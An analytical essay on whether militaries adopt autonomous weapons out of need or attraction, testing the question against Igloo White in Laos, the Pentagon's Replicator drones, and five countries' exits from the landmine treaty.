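Officers who accept autonomous weapons after working with them for twenty years may have grown attached to the machines, or may have learned that they work. Asking the officers would not establish which is true, so the evidence has to come from what people did and when.

### The argument from necessity

People who think that need is driving militaries towards autonomous weapons usually argue in three steps:

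1. Rivals are arming, and some of them will let machines choose targets.
2. Autonomous weapons win battles, because they are fast, hard to jam and cheap enough to use in large numbers.
3. A country that holds back will therefore lose wars to a country that does not.

The claim that rivals are arming is the easiest to support. China has built up its forces for decades, and according to Hicks and Sherman in *Move Fast and Scale*, the Chinese company DJI had nearly controlled the market for small drones and many of their parts. (Kathleen Hicks was the deputy defense secretary who approved the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and Aaron Sherman wrote her speeches.) But a country can make millions of drones and still have people choose the targets. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that China, Russia and Iran had not signed an American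 pledge to use military AI responsibly. That is weak evidence of their plans, since they might refuse to sign anything the United States had written.

The claim about winning battles is harder to support, because most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns drones that steer themselves but don't choose their own targets.

The conclusion follows from these two claims only if keeping a human decision would make a country lose the war. A country could field as many drones as its rival, have a person choose the targets, and lose a few engagements but not the war. Nobody thinks Germany lost the Second World War because it did not use gas on the battlefield, but the American campaign against Japan would have been much weaker if submarines had obeyed the treaty rules.

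More weapons also don't always help the attacker. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, describes a mathematical model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in which growing investment in cyber weapons helps the attacker at first and later the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the same could happen with drone swarms. If so, a country facing a rival's swarm might do better to invest in defence than to build its own swarm.

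### Caitlin Talmadge on technology and escalation

In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues against blaming weapons for escalation. She studied three Cold War cases, involving nuclear weapons, precise targeting, and technology for attacking an enemy's command systems, and concluded that technology is "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation". In her view, leaders decide to escalate for political or military reasons and then look for weapons that let them do it.

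One of her cases is MC 48, a strategy NATO adopted in 1954. It relied on massive nuclear retaliation against a Soviet attack, because NATO's leaders did not think their armies could stop one. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, a summary of her article, explains that the technology for carrying out this threat was still rudimentary. As the technology improved and NATO became more able to carry out the threat, policymakers grew more cautious about escalation. If new weapons had been driving the policy, we would expect policymakers to have grown less cautious.

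South Asian Voices applies the same reasoning to India, which bombed a target inside Pakistan in February 2019 after an attack on Indian forces in Kashmir. Prime Minister Narendra Modi later complained that India had fought the resulting air battle without the French Rafale fighter, which it did not yet have. India had evidently been ready to escalate without its preferred aircraft.

Kroenig, another political scientist, also thinks politics matters more than technology. He argues that new weapons in American and allied hands would tend to preserve the existing balance of power, while China and Russia would probably use an advantage to overturn it. This supports the case for military necessity, because it implies that falling behind would be dangerous. But a Chinese strategist could make the same argument in favor of China and against the United States and its allies.

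Talmadge's article is good evidence against the idea that new weapons cause escalation by themselves, but weaker evidence against attraction, which is something people feel. As Grauer summarises her, the technologies came from deliberate choices by political and military leaders. Some of those leaders may have chosen a weapon because they liked it. Her three cases also come from a contest between two distant superpowers. According to South Asian Voices, technology may matter more between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, where each has more reason to fear that the other will strike first.

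### Four tests

Attraction should survive when a weapon's expected benefit shrinks, while need should grow and fade with the threat. Four tests follow from this difference.

| Test | Result that favours attraction | Result that favours necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Services or countries facing the same enemy choose differently | Organisations with different cultures make the same choice |
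| Results | Use continues although the weapon does badly | Commanders change or drop a weapon that does badly |
| Timing | The wish came before the threat or outlived it | The threat came first, and interest fades with it |
| Alternatives | Nobody examined cheaper or safer options | Officials compared the options and recorded why they rejected them |

Each test can mislead. Two services may face the same enemy but have different jobs. A commander may keep using a poor weapon because there is no better one. A sensible planner prepares for a threat before it arrives, and in an emergency there may be no time to compare alternatives.

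The results should therefore change how likely we think attraction is, but they can't prove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forces keep using a failing weapon 80% of the time when they are attracted to it and 40% of the time when they need it. If we started with even odds, seeing a force keep a failing weapon should raise our estimate of attraction to about 67%. Four results of that strength would raise it to 94% if the tests were independent, but in practice they aren't. For example, a force that has never examined an alternative will probably also keep using a weapon that does badly, because it knows of nothing better.

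### Igloo White in Laos

In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara decided that bombing North Vietnam was not stopping it from supplying the war in the South. Many of the supplies travelled by truck through Laos on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads. A Harvard law professor suggested a barrier of minefields, barbed wire and strong points, and a group of university scientists called the Jasons designed a version with electronic sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the barrier, estimating that it would take six or seven divisions and up to four years. McNamara asked them to evaluate the scientists' report, but appointed a general to build the system before they replied.

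The part in Laos became known as Igloo White. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors that detected sound or ground vibrations. Circling planes relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two of the most powerful computers then available compared them with a map of the trail. Analysts worked out where a convoy was going, and strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes. Wind, thunder and frogs caused false alarms.

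People ordered every attack in Igloo White, so it was not an autonomous weapon. But an Air Force general explained in 1971 that the sensors could show which zone a truck was in but not its exact position, so aircraft used weapons that covered an area. In these attacks, the person who gave the order knew about the target only from the sensor data.

The Air Force measured success by counting trucks, but many American officials did not believe its figures. Senate staff wrote that officials, including Air Force officers, generally reduced the figures by about 30%, while the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency used a formula that reduced them by 75%.

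| Dry season | Trucks the Air Force reported destroyed or damaged | After a 30% discount | After a 75% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

The last season's claim exceeded the number of trucks that the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, puts North Vietnam's truck imports at fewer than 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970. The historian Eduard Mark defends the claims because he found that they roughly matched the imports. That match is hard to reconcile with Nalty's figures unless North Vietnam repaired many damaged trucks and American crews hit them again.

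Even accurate counts would not have shown whether the campaign was working. An analyst for the defense secretary's office estimated that only about a twentieth of North Vietnam's imported cargo started down the trail, and that more than two-thirds of that cargo reached the battlefield. The trucks and most of their cargo came from North Vietnam's allies, who replaced what was lost. In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks that had come down the trail undetected.

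The results test therefore points towards attraction. The Air Force carried out seven campaigns against the trail between 1968 and 1972, and one of its officers complained that it bombed the same points every dry season until they looked like the surface of the moon. Major General Alton Slay, who ran operations in the last campaign, doubted anyone could prove that the sensor-guided night attacks had destroyed "a single truck".

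But the Air Force had lost 541 aircraft in its main bombing campaign against the North, more than three times as many as in the dry-season campaigns over Laos. From 1969 the United States was also withdrawing its troops, and commanders wanted anything that would slow an attack while the troops left. Major General George Keegan, who had been in charge of intelligence for the air campaign, said it impeded perhaps 10 to 15% of the enemy's supplies, about what he had expected. A commander can reasonably commit aircraft and money to a 10% reduction in supplies if he has no way to achieve it with less.

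The timing supports military necessity as the explanation. North Vietnam was using the trail before anyone thought of the sensors, and the Air Force shut down the computer centre in December 1972, five months early, when the fighting had moved elsewhere. Some officers wanted to keep the computer to monitor a ceasefire. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, refused, partly because the sensors had not shown results. His decision counts against the view that military organisations never give up a technology they like.

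McNamara does less well on the test of alternatives. He had considered the existing bombing and had good reason to think it was failing, but he began the barrier without waiting for the chiefs' evaluation. In January 1967 the White House gave it the highest national priority for spending, before it had worked anywhere. Developers tried a wide range of ideas, including a plan for pigeons to carry explosives to enemy trucks, which they dropped partly because pigeons could not distinguish enemy trucks from friendly ones. The generals wanted heavier bombing of the North, and General William Westmoreland later said that up to four divisions in Laos could have cut the trail, but neither alternative was obviously cheaper or safer than the barrier.

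Comparing the people involved is more revealing than comparing the services. The civilian scientists and McNamara wanted the barrier, while nearly every senior officer opposed it. The Air Force had opposed it most, but later ran the part that survived. The United States attacked the trail out of military need, but McNamara's faith in technology helps explain why it used sensors to do so. It may have repeated the campaigns out of habit, because it had already spent billions, or because it lacked better ideas. Nalty's history does not establish which mattered most.

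Nalty puts the initial investment at slightly more than $2 billion. In one place he gives an operating cost of about $200 million a year, but elsewhere he writes that total spending on operations at least equalled the initial investment.

### When innovation makes an army worse

Igloo White did little harm to the American forces that used it, apart from the money and aircrews lost, but some other new weapons and methods have made armies fight worse. Kuo (2022) argues in *Dangerous Changes* that this is most likely when a state has taken on more commitments than it has the resources to meet. Its officers then gamble on a new method and cut what they already have to fund it, before they know whether it works.

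Kuo's main case is the British Army between the world wars. It had an empire to police and might have to fight in Europe, with little money for either. It put great faith in the tank and built armoured formations with too few infantry and guns to support them. In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, German anti-tank guns destroyed many British tanks that had charged ahead alone. The army then had to relearn how to use tanks, infantry and artillery together.

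This case makes the results test harder to use. Kuo traces the gamble to a real shortage, so a weapon's poor performance doesn't prove that enthusiasts forced it on an army. Officers who can't meet their commitments with the forces they have are under great pressure to believe that a new machine will close the gap, and they may be wrong about the machine even when the need is real.

Kuo's argument also suggests checking whether a force is adding autonomous weapons to what it already has or cutting other things to pay for them. If drones don't work as well as expected, a force that kept everything else can still fight, but one that cut infantry, ammunition or the people who check targets will be in much more trouble.

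### What Replicator promised and delivered

On 28 August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and uncrewed boats within two years. It was meant for war with China, which she said had the advantage of "more ships, more missiles, more forces". According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to spread its strength over many machines and make China use expensive missiles against cheap targets.

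By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of systems. The exact number is secret, according to The Washington Times (2025). DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) quotes T.S. Allen, who had directed the drone part of the programme, saying there were "thousands more on contract" when he left earlier that summer. If the "thousands" Hicks promised means at least 2,000, and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, Replicator had delivered less than half of what she promised.

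Maher (2025) reports in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* that Allen still considered the goal within reach. Defense Secretary Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 that the programme had made "enormous strides", a claim that Responsible Statecraft, an outlet critical of American military policy, contrasted with the delivery figures. Late delivery is common in Pentagon programmes, so it is weak evidence of attraction. If the drones did badly in battle and the Pentagon kept buying them, that would be stronger evidence.

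The evidence from timing is mixed. China's build-up came long before Replicator. But Hicks had watched Robert Gates push the Air Force to supply more drones for Iraq and Afghanistan, and later saw the Navy give up its strike drone, so her interest in unmanned weapons predated this plan and began with different enemies. She and Sherman explain that the five-year budget starting in fiscal 2025 was the Biden administration's last major chance to put money into autonomy, and that they needed to show progress before October 2024 to persuade Congress. The threat from China explains why they wanted drones soon, but the budget calendar helps explain why the deadline was two years rather than four.

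Attraction to older weapons can also keep a needed new one out of service. The services faced the same threat from China as Hicks did, yet she and Sherman found that unmanned systems had lagged in all of them, which suggests that the services were attracted to their older weapons. If officers neglected useful drones because they preferred crewed aircraft and ships, Hicks was correcting their bias, even if she had one of her own.

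The systems chosen for Replicator may also be poorly suited to a war over Taiwan. The Pentagon drew on lessons from Ukraine, where the front lines are close together, but fighting over Taiwan would cover much larger distances. The Switchblade 600, one of the first drones chosen, was designed to fly about 40 kilometres, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. Troops could still use the drone from Taiwan or nearby ships, but they would have to get it there first. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the chosen systems have enough range for the Pacific and can cope with its weather. In July 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation into these matters.

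Outsiders cannot apply the test of alternatives to Replicator, because the Pentagon has released so little information about it. The Congressional Research Service writes that this could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon adequately analysed the capabilities and costs. Some observers also feared that Replicator would take money from ammunition and long-range anti-ship missiles for the Pacific, the kind of trade Kuo warns about. The known sums were modest by Pentagon standards: $300 million that the department asked to move from other uses in 2023, $200 million from Congress in 2024 and a request for another $500 million in 2025. Officials also said that the drones would supplement larger weapons rather than replace them.

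Using large numbers of drones could weaken human control even if nobody intends it. A military flying 1,000 drones needs 1,000 pilots if each drone has its own, but only 20 people if each person supervises 50. The Congressional Research Service mentions staffing as an open question, and Bajak reports that experts expected faster machines, especially in swarms, to turn people into supervisors. A commander who buys thousands of drones to match China's numbers may then have too few people to approve each attack. The need for autonomy would then be real, but the decision to buy so many drones would have helped create it.

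### Leaving the landmine treaty

Some governments have shown few signs of enthusiasm when giving up a limit on weapons. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland decided to leave the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

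Anti-personnel mines resemble autonomous weapons because nobody decides whom a mine kills once a soldier has laid it. The treaty bans mines that the victim sets off, but allows charges that a soldier detonates while watching the target. It therefore protects a simple form of human control, which the five countries wanted to be free to give up.

The timing strongly suggests that the five governments left the treaty out of military necessity. They had belonged to it for 12 to 22 years, and they left after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Mines are cheap and old, and few officers build a career on them. Some firms planned to produce mines again, but mostly after governments had announced that they were leaving.

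Governments also had recent evidence that mines work. Russian minefields did much to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. Finland's army had replaced some of its old mines with a safer alternative, charges that soldiers set off themselves. These need someone to keep watch, which is difficult along a border of more than 1,300 kilometres. The Red Cross and other critics replied that mines kill mostly civilians, often years after a war, and that their military value does not justify these deaths.

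Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty and criticised Finland for leaving. Norway's circumstances explain this difference better than attraction in the other five countries does. Its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, and its government was unusually attached to the ban because Norway had hosted the conference that negotiated the treaty. Someone who applied the comparison test mechanically would overlook these circumstances and count the difference as evidence of attraction.

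Finland's army had also wanted to keep its mines well before 2022, and partly because of its resistance, the country didn't join the treaty until 2012. That preference probably made it easier for Finland to leave, but the army had held it for years without getting the country to withdraw. The politicians changed their minds when the danger grew. Enthusiasm for mines cannot easily explain why five governments with different armies and histories, all facing the same threat, decided to leave within a few months.

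### How fear and enthusiasm reinforce each other

The landmine case is fairly clear because nobody thinks mines will transform war. But many officials believe autonomous weapons will, and this belief changes how they see a rival's programme.

Suppose American analysts estimate a 30% chance that China will field autonomous swarms within five years. An official who expects swarms to make China slightly stronger can wait for better information. Another, who expects swarms to decide a war, will read the same estimate as a 30% chance of defeat and want American swarms as soon as possible. Both officials are responding to a threat, but the second official's alarm comes mostly from a belief about the technology.

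The American programme then gives Chinese officers a reason to speed up theirs. This is the security dilemma in peacetime. Legro illustrates the dilemma with the legend of King Arthur's last battle. Two armies that distrusted each other were negotiating when a soldier drew his sword to kill a snake, and both sides attacked.

Software makes this problem worse because outsiders can't count it. In a 2019 article that Grauer reviews, Horowitz pointed out that AI research also has civilian uses, so governments struggle to tell how far a rival has got with autonomous weapons. He thought this could start an arms race if fear of the rival outweighed officers' unease about using unproven machines, but he considered that unlikely in the short term. Officers' distrust of the weapons can therefore slow an arms race between countries, in addition to protecting human control in their own units.

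A real threat also creates attraction to a weapon, because it brings funding for programmes and careers that later give people a stake in the weapon. When the threat fades, those people have reasons to look for another. By then it may be impossible to divide the blame neatly between attraction and necessity, because each has helped produce the other. Analysts can still ask which came first and what would have happened without it.

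### Records that could separate the two

The most useful evidence would be internal records of the options that officials rejected. Historians can judge McNamara's barrier because they know what the Joint Chiefs objected to, when McNamara asked them and when he went ahead. Similar evidence for Replicator would be a paper comparing small drones with longer-range missiles, sea mines or more ammunition for a war over Taiwan. If officials wrote one before the August 2023 announcement and the drones did best, necessity would be the better explanation. If they wrote it afterwards or compared only drones, attraction would be.

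Records can also be misleading, because officials write them knowing that an auditor or historian may read them, so it helps to compare them with what the officials did. If a programme's managers cancelled their own trials after bad results, they probably cared whether the weapon worked. Managers who changed the measure of success may have cared more about keeping the weapon. An air force might do this by counting damaged trucks instead of the supplies that still got through.

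A field trial would be better evidence than any memo of whether drones need to attack without human control. Engineers could fly the same drones against the same jamming and decoys in three ways: with a person approving each attack, with a person able to stop it, and with nobody involved after launch. They would record how many correct and wrong targets the drones hit and how long each attack took. Suppose the drones hit 70 of 100 targets with a person approving each attack and 72 with nobody involved. Two extra hits would not by themselves justify removing the person, particularly if the wrong hits also rose. If the drones hit only 20 with approval and 72 with nobody involved, the case for necessity would be very strong.

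Another test is whether an army goes back to human approval when the threat recedes. If the war in Ukraine ended and the Ukrainian army went back to having a person approve each attack wherever jamming was no longer a problem, that would suggest it had given its weapons more autonomy out of need. Need would be harder to accept as the explanation if an army kept the more autonomous setting in peacetime, when it had time to check.

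Most of the records will come too late to influence the decisions they describe. Nalty's history of the truck campaign appeared more than thirty years after the computers in Thailand shut down. Congress can ask for this information sooner. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could require reports on Replicator by law or have the Government Accountability Office review the programme. Either could cover the alternatives that the Pentagon rejected.
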